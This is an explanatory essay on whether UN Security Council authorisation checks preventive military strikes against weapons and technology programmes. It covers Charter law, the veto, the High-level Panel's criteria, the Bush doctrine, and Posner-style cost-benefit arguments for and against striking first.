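# International authorisation as a check on preventive strikes against technology programmes

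## Preventive force and how the United Nations authorises it

Preventive force is military action or sabotage against a danger that is neither present nor imminent. States have used it against foreign nuclear reactors, chemical plants and other programmes because of what these might later produce. On the usual reading of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that almost every state has joined, preventive force is lawful only with approval from the Security Council, a body of fifteen governments. States have often used it without that approval. It is disputed whether a body that can approve or refuse force in advance deters unjustified strikes, and much of the dispute depends on a few definitions and voting rules.

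### Preventive and pre-emptive force

Pre-emptive force is force against an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen. Imminence separates it from preventive force, and the usual test of imminence comes from an incident in December 1837. Canadian militiamen loyal to Britain crossed into the United States at night and drove the crew off the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been ferrying volunteers and supplies to rebels in Canada. They set the boat on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no moment for deliberation", and that the force had to stay within that necessity. Lawyers still cite this formula as the Caroline test.

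A common example of lawful pre-emption is a hypothetical from the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who argued that the United States could have attacked the Japanese fleet first if it had found it on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941. O'Connell (2002), in *The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense*, accepts this if the United States also had clear and convincing intelligence that the fleet was under orders to attack. The standard example of preventive force is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was still building. Israel attacked because it feared the weapons Iraq might one day make there, and it put forward no evidence that an Iraqi attack was imminent.

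Authors use different terms. O'Connell, a professor of international law, uses "preemptive" for strikes like the one on Osirak and "anticipatory" for the Pearl Harbor kind. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane call the Osirak kind "preventive". In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they use "imminent" for an attack when missiles are already in flight and, more loosely, when a state has mobilised forces with apparently aggressive intent.

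### What the Charter permits

Under the general ban in Article 2(4), members may not use or threaten force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. A few scholars have tried to read this narrowly. Anthony D'Amato argued that the Osirak raid broke no rule because it compromised neither Iraq's territory nor its independence. The Security Council had unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter, and O'Connell thinks that vote helped to settle the broad reading.

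Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". A threat is enough, so the Council can act before anyone has attacked. Under Article 42, it may use force if it considers that sanctions and similar measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first.

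Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. It does not mention imminent attacks. O'Connell reports that international lawyers generally agree that a state need not wait to be hit when it is certain an attack is coming, though she also cites a commentary on the Charter that found no consensus on when the right begins. No international court had settled the question when she wrote.

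The law on preventive force is less in doubt. Buchanan and Keohane agree with most authorities that it permits such force if, and only if, the Security Council authorises it. They concede that one could argue that the Genocide Convention sometimes justifies preventive force without the Council's authorisation, or that even the Council may approve force only against a threat to *international* peace.

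### How the Council authorises force

The Charter's drafters intended members to place troops at the Security Council's disposal by special agreement under Article 43. Such agreements proved hard to conclude, so the Council began authorising willing states to use their own forces, starting with Korea in 1950. An authorisation permits states to fight but does not oblige them to. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report, traces this history and notes that no article of the Charter specifically provides for the practice, though members now accept it as well established.

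One or more members of the UN Security Council propose a draft resolution, and the members negotiate its wording and vote. The draft needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although Article 27 requires the permanent members' "concurring votes". The Council's *Resolution 678 (1990)*, which authorised the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, passed by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. Cuba and Yemen, which had no veto, voted against it.

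A draft resolution can also fail despite ample support. In September 2026, eleven members voted for an American-backed text to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, Russia and the Soviet Union before it had blocked 162 resolutions by August 2026, and the United States had used its veto ninety-five times. France and Britain have not used theirs since 1989.

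Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. This duty does not apply to votes under Chapter VII, which covers the use of force, so a permanent member can veto a Chapter VII resolution about its own preventive strike.

A resolution authorising force normally includes a finding under Article 39, the phrase "acting under Chapter VII" and a decision to authorise force, often in the words "all necessary means". In Resolution 678 the Council gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply with its earlier demands, authorised the states co-operating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if it did not, and asked them to report regularly on what they did. Diplomats watch for that phrase. According to Security Council Report, some members objected to it in 2008 in what appears to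 have been a French draft of a statement, rather than a resolution, about Chad, and got it removed. When the Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea from 2006 onwards, it cited Article 41, which covers measures short of force, partly so that nobody could read the text as permission to attack.

The Security Council has the legal power to approve preventive strikes on weapons programmes, but none of the authorisations that Security Council Report lists, from Korea in 1950 to Chad in 2007, approved one. Nearly all of them concern invasions, civil wars and their aftermath. One let Britain stop oil tankers bound for the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia.

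### Self-defence reports and the General Assembly

A state acting in self-defence needs no permission, but Article 51 requires it to report its actions to the Council "immediately". The report is usually a letter to the Council's president, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. The United States and Britain each sent one on 7 October 2001, the day they began bombing Afghanistan. Failing to report can count against a state later. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the United States' claim that it had been defending El Salvador against Nicaragua. The court noted, among other facts, that El Salvador had never reported an attack to the Council.

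The reporting requirement in Article 51 is a weak check on force. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the state using force reports on itself, that the article sets no criteria for judging the report, and that an unconvincing report has no consequences.

When a veto blocks the Council, the matter can go to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. A majority of members can call a special session. The Assembly may discuss any question of peace and security and may make recommendations by a two-thirds majority. Under the Charter, however, it may not make a recommendation on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions in that dispute, unless the Council asks, and it must refer any question that requires action to the Council.

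Since 2022 the Assembly has also had to hold a public debate within ten working days of every veto. It did so on 1 October 2026 over the Iran vote. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China's delegate defended the veto and blamed American strikes on Iran for the impasse, while the European Union's delegate argued for keeping the monitors. The Assembly's president was to send the Council a summary. The veto stood, as the procedure gives the Assembly no power to reverse one.

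### Permission, fact-finding and judgement

An outside body can check a strike in more than one way, and arguments about "UN approval" often fail to distinguish them. Authorisation means permission given beforehand, and it is the only check that can forbid a strike before it happens. Its weakness is that the body must decide on the evidence that governments have at the time and are willing to show.

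Fact-finders establish what a programme is doing but do not decide whether to use force against it. The Security Council may investigate any situation that could lead to international friction. For nuclear programmes, the main fact-finder is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects facilities and reports to its own Board and to the Council. Its findings can inform a decision about force beforehand or a judgement of an attack afterwards. After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, the IAEA's director general testified that the agency had found no evidence of unlawful weapons work in Iraq. O'Connell writes that this testimony impressed many of the delegates who later condemned Israel.

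The Council, the Court or a specially created commission can judge a use of force afterwards. An independent commission on Kosovo called NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which the Council had not authorised, "illegal but legitimate". The Court's rulings bind the parties to a case, but if the losing state ignores a ruling, the winner's recourse under the Charter is to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Some governments have argued that a Council resolution can approve a use of force retroactively, a claim that Security Council Report lists as still deeply controversial.

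### Two errors, and two senses of "unjustified"

Any rule about preventive force has to trade off the risk of striking a harmless programme against the risk of leaving a dangerous one alone. Let *p* be the probability that a programme is dangerous, *H* the harm if nobody stops a dangerous one, and *C* the harm from striking a harmless one. Assume, in favour of striking, that a strike always works and does no harm when the danger is real. Striking then has the lower expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*).

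If the feared harm is nine times the harm of a mistaken strike, the threshold for striking is a one-in-ten chance that the programme is dangerous. A state that struck every programme just above that threshold would hit a harmless one about nine times out of ten, and by its own reckoning every strike would be correct. A state that fears a larger catastrophe needs weaker evidence to strike. The threshold drops further if the state leaves harm to other people out of *C*.

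Requiring outside approval reduces the number of strikes, but it improves the choice of strikes only if the approving body refuses requests to strike harmless programmes more often than requests to strike dangerous ones. To do that, its members have to vote at least roughly in line with the evidence. A body that refused requests at random would block warranted and unwarranted strikes in the same proportion.

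Waiting for better evidence can make a threat harder to avert. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of Britain and France, which had better reason to regard Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 would have had to sacrifice more to avert it.

A strike can be unjustified in two ways. It is mistaken if the programme was not producing what the attacker feared, and unreasonable if the evidence available at the time did not warrant it, regardless of what inspectors find afterwards. A strike can be one without the other, because a government may act on good intelligence that turns out to be false, or on a hunch that turns out to be true. Buchanan and Keohane want reviewers to examine both points, and they apply both to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine months after the invasion, they wrote, one could argue that the United States had shown neither that Iraq had weapons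 of mass destruction when it was invaded nor that there had been good reason to believe it did.

A body deciding whether to authorise a strike can judge only whether the case for it is reasonable, because the facts are still in dispute. Those who review the strike afterwards may learn the facts, if enough evidence survives, but they must avoid judging the attacker by information that nobody had at the time.

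### Why technology programmes are hard cases

The Caroline test suits threats from fleets and armies, which are visible and imminent, but it suits technology programmes poorly. Much of their equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. A reactor can produce medical isotopes or plutonium for a bomb, and a pesticide factory can use much of the same equipment as one that makes nerve agents. An inspector may therefore describe the equipment correctly and still not know what the owner intends to do with it.

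Programmes also take years, and for most of that time no attack is being prepared, so the necessity of using force is not "instant". Yet once a weapon is finished, it may be too late to destroy it safely. Legally, a half-built reactor is even further from an armed attack than possession of weapons of mass destruction, which O'Connell argues does not amount to one either.

The American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reach a similar result for artificial intelligence in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence as a ground for responding. But they also conclude that much cyber sabotage, such as corrupting an AI system's training data, would probably fall below the legal threshold of "force". If they are right, a state could set back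 a rival's programme this way without triggering Article 2(4), and so would not need the Council's authorisation.

Intent is the hardest part to establish. In the Pearl Harbor example, the deciding fact was an order to attack, which a codebreaker might have read. In the early years of a weapons programme there may be no such order to find, because the government may not yet have decided whether to build the weapon, let alone use it.

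## The case for requiring Security Council approval

The UN's best-known defence of requiring approval is in *A More Secure World* (2004), a report by the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Kofi Annan, then the UN's secretary-general, had asked the sixteen-member Panel how to strengthen collective security. The Panel considered a state that was acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, "with allegedly hostile intent", when no attack was imminent. It asked whether a country that felt threatened could strike first without going to the Security Council.

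The Panel held that a government with good arguments and good evidence for preventive action should put them to the Security Council, which can authorise it. If the Council declines, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force. The Panel considered unilateral preventive action too great a risk to global order because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

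The Panel held that the Council could approve preventive force, even against a distant threat, and wanted the Council to act earlier than it had in the past. It admitted that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, but its remedy was to reform the Council rather than look for another authority.

Annan had already argued in his "fork in the road" speech to the General Assembly (2003), six months after the invasion of Iraq, that states using force for anything beyond self-defence need the "unique legitimacy provided by the United Nations" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *A Story of Two Speeches*). He described the opposing doctrine as a claim that states may attack while the weapons they fear are still in development, and warned that it would set a precedent for lawless force by others. But he also told governments that they had to deal with the fears behind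 unilateral action. The Irish Times' *We have come to a fork in the road* reported that one possibility was to discuss criteria for early authorisation of coercive measures.

### Five criteria and the 2005 World Summit

The Panel drafted such criteria. Before authorising force, it proposed, the Council should always ask:

1. Seriousness of threat: is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify force at first sight?
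2. Proper purpose: is the main aim to halt or avert that threat, whatever other motives are involved?
3. Last resort: has the Council explored every non-military option, and are there reasonable grounds to think the others would fail?
4. Proportional means: are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum necessary?
5. Balance of consequences: is there a reasonable chance of success, and is acting unlikely to turn out worse than not acting?

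For preventive cases, the Panel also wanted credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. It hoped that governments answering the same questions would agree more often and that fewer would then bypass the Council, though it did not expect the criteria to produce agreement with "push-button predictability". The criteria set no standard of proof and do not specify who should assess the evidence, so two members could apply them in good faith and still vote differently.

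Annan drew on the Panel's work in his United Nations report for the 2005 World Summit and recommended that the Council adopt criteria of this kind in a resolution. In the summit's final document, governments reaffirmed that the Charter was sufficient for the full range of threats and that the Council had authority to mandate coercive action, but they left out the criteria.

### What rivals would do with the same right

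One argument for requiring approval is that if one state may strike preventively, every state may. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle available to every nation, because India and Pakistan could then each claim a right to attack the other. The philosopher David Luban repeats the example in *Preventive War* (2004) and adds other hostile neighbours, including Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Israel and Syria. He notes that during the Cold War the same principle would have justified a first strike by either superpower if it had briefly gained a military advantage.

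Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, uses an argument from the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain how permitting preventive strikes can make attacks more likely. Suppose two rivals live in a world where states seldom strike first. Neither has much reason to expect an attack, so each is safer waiting and knows that the other is too. If preventive strikes become permissible, the first state has more to fear, because its rival may attack on the basis of a private estimate of risk that nobody else can predict. The rival knows this, and so has more reason to fear the first state. Either could then attack in self-defence because it expects the other to do the same.

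This works only if the rival's plans respond to one's own. Shue concedes that a threat does not make an enemy of a state already determined to attack, though it may make that state more desperate. Shue therefore thinks that any threat of preventive force must identify its targets precisely. A vague threat of preventive attack gives states that had no hostile plans a reason to form some, although vagueness can help deterrence, since an adversary unsure which actions would trigger a response may avoid anything close to them. Council approval has an advantage here that the Panel did not mention. A resolution can name one state and the conditions it must meet, whereas a government can change its own list of dangerous regimes without notice.

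It is less clear how often the spiral happens. The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War* opposes preventive war but observes that the 2003 invasion of Iraq had not yet led other states to imitate it. Perhaps one violation does little damage to a rule that most states still follow. Luban judges a moral rule by what would happen if states mostly obeyed it, which is a reasonable way to choose a rule but does not show whether they would obey it. *Striking First* (2003) reports no known case in which international law had blocked a decision to go to war.

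### Why the threatened state is a poor judge

A frightened government has to estimate what a rival government will do years from now, and the rival's own leaders may not know what they will want by then. Luban distrusts even an honest estimate, because reasonable people weigh such evidence differently and people seldom think rationally when the stakes are very high. Starting a war does not settle the question, because nobody can then find out whether the feared attack would have come.

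Luban shows how a modest annual risk can be made to look like an imminent attack. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in any one year, and assume that the years are independent. The chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which reaches a threshold *T* when *N* = log(1 − *T*) / log(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10% and a government treats an 80% chance as equivalent to an imminent attack, it needs to look only about fifteen years ahead to reach that threshold. Yet a 10% annual risk suggests that the rival probably has no intention of attacking. Luban concludes that the numbers must rest on facts about the rival's record, policies and intentions, but a threatened state finds those facts the hardest to judge calmly.

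A state that decides for itself whether a strike is justified can also change its justification afterwards. After the invasion of Iraq, John Bolton, an American undersecretary of state, said that whether Saddam Hussein had possessed weapons of mass destruction "isn't really the issue". He argued that the capability Iraq had sought was what mattered, and pointed to the "coterie" of scientists that Saddam had kept. Shue guessed that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

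This is a strong argument for an outside judge, but it supports a court or a technical commission equally as well as the Security Council. Outsiders also have their own bias, since a distant state may discount the harm that the threatened state would suffer if the danger were real.

### The veto as a fuse

The American political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse, which breaks an electrical circuit before too strong a current sets the wiring on fire. If the Council could authorise force against a great power or its close ally, that power might fight back, and an operation meant to remove one danger would become a world war. The veto blocks such an authorisation, so on this view a deadlocked Council may be working as its designers intended.

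Some of the UN's founders made much the same argument. Senator Tom Connally, speaking for the United States in an early UN debate, argued that a decision taken against the determined opposition of permanent members would mean war. He added that permanent members must not use the veto to frustrate the UN's work. In *Five to Rule Them All*, Bosco describes two ideas of the Council's role that sometimes compete: maintaining international peace in general, and preventing conflict between the great powers. In his comparison, Claude gives priority to preventing great-power conflict.

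Pérez Gil (2026), in *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council*, credits the system with eighty-one years without a war between the great powers. That is hard to establish, since nuclear weapons have existed for just as long. The Korean War is better evidence for Claude's argument. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council in June 1950 and so could not veto the American-led operation, and the new communist government in Beijing did not hold China's seat. By the end of the year, Chinese and American troops were fighting each other.

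The comparison between a veto and a fuse is imperfect. A blown fuse stops the current, but a state that is refused approval can still strike alone, in which case the danger of escalation remains. The argument therefore depends on whether a refusal restrains states that want to strike.

### Whether approval can make a preventive war just

Some writers on the ethics of war think no vote could justify a preventive attack. In *Preventive war is wrong*, Reichberg and Syse (2025) draw on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, to defend this view. Grotius held that a war first needs a just cause, such as an attack that is under way or about to begin. He did not count a neighbour's growing power as one, because nobody may punish a wrong before it happens. Without a just cause, legitimate authority is at best a mitigating factor. Reichberg and Syse were condemning the Israeli and American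 attacks on Iran in June 2025, but their reasoning would apply equally to an attack the Council had approved.

Byrne (2011), a review of essays on preemption, quotes the political scientist Neta Crawford as arguing that preventive force undermines an international order based on law, whether or not the Council authorises it. She therefore thought the High-level Panel was unwise to promote it. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, rejected the 2026 strikes on Iran and looked to multilateral bodies for diplomacy rather than for authorisation to use force. *The Just-War Tradition and Preventive War* quotes him as saying that states could use these bodies to resolve conflicts "in a bloodless and more just way".

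The philosophers Michael Walzer and David Luban supply good arguments for the stricter position of requiring Security Council approval, but neither quite holds it. Walzer's main worry, as Luban reconstructs it, is that preventive war makes killing part of ordinary politics, because states would go to war over decisions that governments make all the time, such as starting an arms programme or joining an alliance. Yet Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) permits first strikes once there is a "sufficient threat", which can exist before an attack is imminent.

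In *No Strikes* (The New Republic, 2002), Walzer opposed the coming war against Iraq as neither just nor necessary, but wrote that a war to enforce UN weapons inspections there in the 1990s would have been just. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and the peace terms had made it "a state on parole". Here the just cause is a broken obligation, and the UN matters both because it imposed that obligation and because it votes on the use of force. The argument would not apply to a state with a worrying laboratory but no such history.

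Luban makes a different exception. He would permit preventive war against a rogue state, which he defines as one with a militarist policy, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to threaten others. Only the intended victim may fight such a war. He thought Iran or Israel might have had a case against Saddam's Iraq by that test, but the United States and Britain had none. This exception is hard to reconcile with the case for Council approval, because it leaves the decision to the party with most reason to be afraid and excludes the willing third parties that the Council usually authorises.

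### Vetoes, delay and self-interested votes

Critics object that the veto protects the permanent members and their friends. The usual historical reply is that there would have been no Charter without it. The American Historical Association doubts that any of the five permanent members would have ratified a charter that let the Council impose sanctions on them against their will. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) adds that the 1945 compromise also limited the veto, in ways that helped the UN become a forum for discussion and persuasion. A veto can only block approval, so people who mainly fear unjustified strikes may think it errs on the safer side.

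These replies explain the privilege but do not remove it, so the objection stands. A permanent member can still veto any condemnation of its own strike, and the five include the states best able to carry out such strikes. A permanent member can also block authorised force against a dangerous programme in a country it protects, however good the evidence. The veto, which Claude compared to a fuse, was designed to work this way.

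The Panel answered the complaint that the Council is slow by arguing that there is time to deliberate if a threat is not imminent, and that the state may defend itself if it becomes imminent. But by then it may be too late to destroy the programme safely. Walzer treats Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak as a possible exception for this reason, since bombing the reactor once it was running would have endangered civilians for miles around. A public debate also gives the target time to move or bury its equipment.

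Inspections partly remedy the problem of delay. Walzer points out that UN inspectors in Iraq supervised the destruction of materials that would have been dangerous to bomb, so a delay with inspectors at work is quite different from one in which nothing happens. But inspectors need the backing of force, and in the 1990s nobody was willing to supply it. Walzer expected that if that continued, many opponents of the war would very reluctantly end up supporting it. The objection about delay therefore still holds where the opportunity is closing and inspectors cannot get in or do their work.

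The hardest objection to answer is that members vote according to their interests. Walzer noted that France and Russia, old trading partners of Iraq, were renewing their ties with it as support for the inspections faded. Defenders can reply that the members' agreement is significant because their interests conflict, especially when none of the five permanent members, who are often rivals, has vetoed a resolution. But states can trade their votes or be punished for them. The United States, for example, cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the 1990 resolution on Kuwait.

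Suppose, for illustration, that the Council would approve 20% of requests to strike dangerous programmes and 2% of requests to strike harmless ones. If a programme had an even chance of being dangerous beforehand, approval would raise that chance to about 91%, while refusal would lower it only to about 45%. Approval would therefore be useful evidence of danger, but a government that was refused would learn almost nothing. The Council would turn down 98% of requests to strike harmless programmes, but also 80% of requests to strike dangerous ones, and in those cases the government would have to rely on deterrence and containment.

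## The case for striking without international approval

When the Security Council refuses a request to use force, the state that asked is left with deterrence and containment. Supporters of acting alone argue that these might not stop some dangers. If a hostile ruler may soon have a weapon that can destroy a city, they say, no government should let its people's lives depend on the votes of the Council's fifteen members, most of which the weapon will never threaten.

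The idea that states may decide for themselves when to use force is older than the UN Charter. Schmitt (2003), in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*, quotes an 1866 edition of Henry Wheaton's textbook, according to which states have no common judge and each may decide for itself which injuries justify force. Wheaton meant injuries that a state had already suffered, whereas modern supporters extend the right to injuries that have not yet happened. Most of them accept the Charter's general ban on force but want to widen the exception for self-defence, which does not require a Security Council vote.

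### The 2002 National Security Strategy

George W. Bush's administration made this view American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that a country that waited for threats to take shape fully would have "waited too long". That September, the *National Security Strategy of the United States* argued that deterrence had worked against the Soviet Union, which disliked risk, but was less likely to work against rulers willing to gamble with their own people's lives. It added that terrorists who sought martyrdom and had no territory to lose would be harder still to deter, and that a ruler might secretly give them a weapon.

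The George W. Bush administration accepted that lawyers had usually required an imminent threat to justify striking first, most often a visible mobilisation of armies and fleets. But the weapons it feared could be hidden and used without warning, so there might be no visible preparations. It concluded that "we must adapt the concept of imminent threat", and that the case for acting grew with the size of the threat, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration called this preemption, but using force against an attack with no known time or place is preventive.

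Under the 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States would seek international support but would "not hesitate to act alone". Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said that cases for striking first would always be few and that the risks of waiting had to "far outweigh" the risks of acting. That test is demanding as written, but the Strategy left it to the American government alone to apply.

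A government can try to use a checklist to test its own judgement. Schmitt reprints one that Barry Schneider, a specialist in weapons proliferation, published in 1995. Its eleven questions include whether the enemy is undeterrable, whether the attacker knows exactly where the key targets are, and whether it has exhausted every non-military option. The analyst Charles Knight applied the list to Iraq in September 2002 and argued that the case for war failed it. The United States invaded six months later, though its formal legal case relied on old Council resolutions, not on the new doctrine.

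### Yoo's legal argument

John Yoo, a law professor who was then a senior official in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made a legal case for the doctrine. In *International Law and the War in Iraq* (2003), he argued that a judgement of imminence should consider the probability of an attack, the harm it would do and whether diplomacy was practical. He went further in *Using Force* (2004), arguing that lawyers had borrowed the imminence rule largely from criminal law and that it made little sense between states. His objection is understandable, since a state that fears an attack next month cannot go to the police as a person could.

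An October 2002 Office of Legal Counsel opinion for the president made the central claim that the probability needed to justify anticipatory self-defence falls as the possible harm from an attack increases. The threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*) follows the same logic. If the feared harm (*H*) is 99 times the harm of a mistaken strike (*C*), a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify striking.

The arithmetic is sound, but the legal precedents are weaker. The Office relied heavily on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when its own lawyers had called the Soviet missile bases an "immediate threat" although nothing suggested that Moscow would soon fire the missiles. But President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and did not bomb the bases. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote that Kennedy had not invoked self-defence and had acted under a resolution of the Organization of American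 States. The opinion cites Chayes, but his account makes Cuba a precedent for asking a multilateral body first.

The Office also cited an International Court of Justice ruling to argue that imminence depends on probability as well as timing. But the court held in that case that the peril Hungary alleged was not imminent because it was uncertain. The court used probability to make the test harder to pass, while Yoo wanted to use it to make the test easier whenever the feared harm was large enough.

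Even the opinion treats a factory or reactor as a more complicated case than a missile ready for launch, because the harm may be as great but the attack is more remote. Technology programmes are usually the more complicated case. According to a commentary in Just Security, an online law journal, the Bush administration's reading allowed force even when the probability of an attack was "relatively low", and no official under President Obama was known to have endorsed it.

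Imminence also makes a claim easier to check, because other governments can see troops massing on a border but cannot observe the probability of a future attack. A defence of the doctrine published by the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, replaced imminence with "necessity", judged by the size of the threat, its likelihood, the alternatives to force and consistency with the Charter. It then applied this test to Iraq, starting from the statement that Saddam Hussein had possessed chemical and biological weapons. Searchers found no stockpiles of either after the invasion.

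### Richard Posner's example

The American judge Richard Posner (2004) gave the simplest version of the argument in *Preventive War*, a post on the blog he shared with the economist Gary Becker. He wrote that "analytically" imminence should not be an absolute condition of going to war. He argued that a rational government compares the costs and benefits of war to the nation, and that the remoteness of an attack is only one of the things that affect them.

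*Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (Healy, 2004), a hostile reply by the sociologist Kieran Healy, reproduces Posner's numerical example. An adversary has a 0.5 chance of attacking once it has built up its forces, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected loss is 50. The victim can cut the expected loss to 20 by spending 15 on defence, for a total of 35. A preventive strike today costs 5 and removes the danger completely. Since 5 is less than 35, the strike is justified.

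If the strike also does a harm of 40 to the people of the target state, the total loss rises from 5 to 45. That is more than 35, so the state considering the strike should spend the money on defence and wait.

The result also depends on the probability. Posner's defence spending cuts the expected loss by three-fifths, from 50 to 20. If it cuts the loss by the same fraction at every probability *p*, waiting with the extra defence costs 15 + 40*p*. Waiting without it costs 100*p*, which is less when *p* is below 25%. The table compares these options with a strike, whose cost does not depend on *p*.

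| Chance of attack | Wait, no extra defence | Wait, spend 15 on defence | Strike, own losses only | Strike, including harm of 40 to the target's people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 5 | 45 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| 5% | 5 | 17 | 5 | 45 |

A government that counts only its own losses breaks even at a 5% chance of attack, where 100*p* equals 5. If it also counts the 40, it breaks even at 75%, where 15 + 40*p* equals 45, even though nothing about the adversary has changed.

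Posner's original comparison can mislead because it sets the strike against a policy that includes 15 of defence spending. If a government treats that spending as unavoidable, a strike costing 5 looks cheaper even when the chance of attack is zero. The fair comparison is with the cheapest alternative, which is to do nothing extra when an attack is unlikely.

### An honest probability

If the break-even point is 5%, a government that puts the danger at 10% should strike and one that puts it at 3% should not. Evidence about what a foreign ruler will want in several years can seldom show which estimate is right. The person choosing between them may also have already decided on war. One commenter on Healy's post argued that the Nuremberg Principles outlawed preventive war because so many inputs to the calculation are subjective that governments can adjust them to fit a decision they have already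 made.

Posner admitted that the likelihood and size of a future attack are hard to estimate, citing the failure to find weapons in Iraq, but he did not think this a compelling argument against preventive war. He has a point, because a government that ignores every danger it cannot measure is in effect treating the probability as zero. Healy replied that if nobody can supply the numbers, talk of costs and benefits is rhetoric rather than calculation.

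Very large harms make the problem worse. In *Invading the Moon* (2004), Healy quotes a satirist, writing as the Medium Lobster, who put the chance of an attack from the moon at five in a billion and said it would end civilisation and all life on Earth. At that probability, a strike costing 5 breaks even if the feared loss is a billion, ten million times the loss in Posner's example. Anyone who treats extinction as an unlimited loss will exceed that figure. The example is satire, but it exposes a real defect in the rule, which justifies a strike on almost any suspicion once the harm is large enough.

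The economist John Quiggin agreed with Posner that consequences are what count, but asked in *Consequentialism for beginners* (Quiggin, 2004) whether to judge the single war or the general rule. He favoured a rule against preventive war because governments know too little and overrate their own abilities. His readers pointed out that a decision not to strike is just as uncertain. In *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (Quiggin, 2004), he conceded that his argument had a gap there, but held that the two choices only seemed equally uncertain and that the case for caution remained strong.

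### Whose losses count

Posner referred to costs and benefits "to the nation". The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on Healy's post, called this a recipe for aggressive war and noted that it would also justify a nuclear attack by fanatics who cared little for their own survival. In a post titled *Clauswitz and the ghost in the machine of war* (2004), the law professor Kenneth Anderson similarly complains that even someone who thinks only about consequences has to decide whether the doctrine concerns the consequences for everybody or just for one side. Schneider's checklist has the same gap, since it covers whether the American homeland and allies would be safe from retaliation but not how many people the strike would kill in the target state.

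Supporters can reasonably reply that if foreigners' losses count, they also count in the later war. Suppose the attack Posner fears would lead to a war in which the target's own people lose *X*. If the chance of attack is 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is 35 + 0.5*X*. The expected loss from striking is 45, so the strike is better once *X* is more than 20. Counting everyone's losses can therefore favour a strike. It favours restraint when the strike is bloody and the war it averts is unlikely or small.

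Posner's historical example is March 1936, when Germany moved troops into the Rhineland, a border region that treaties required it to keep free of soldiers, and France and Britain did not respond with force. A short war then might have spared Germans, as well as everyone else, a far worse one. But the example is an awkward precedent for acting on a forecast, because Germany had already openly broken its treaty obligations, and France could have enforced them without guessing at German intentions. People also cite 1936 because they know what happened in 1939, which governments at the time could not foresee with the same certainty.

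Yoo considers a wider range of costs and benefits than Posner. In *Using Force* he proposes weighing the costs and benefits to the stability of the international system, which he regards as a public good that the United States and its allies supply. On that view, a state that removes a common danger bears the whole burden while others share the benefit, so states may strike too rarely. But the state that decides whether to strike is also the one most likely to confuse its own interests with the system's. The argument would also give the leading power a special right, and it is hard to see why China or Russia would accept that.

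### When waiting costs too much

In *Optimal War and Jus ad Bellum* (2005), the American law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes model how states decide whether to use force against "rogue" states. They conclude that expanding the self-defence exception beyond imminent threats may be proper under certain conditions, and they call this "preemptive" self-defence. Since self-defence needs no authorisation, the change would let states act in those cases without the Council's approval. Posner and Sykes also discuss the Council's role and collective security.

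Their conclusion is conditional, and some of the conditions may concern timing. A government can usually wait, learn more and strike later, whereas Richard Posner's example allows only a choice between striking today and never striking. The commenter who raised Nuremberg also pointed out that war is irreversible, so whoever starts one gives up the option of starting it later on better terms, and that option has value.

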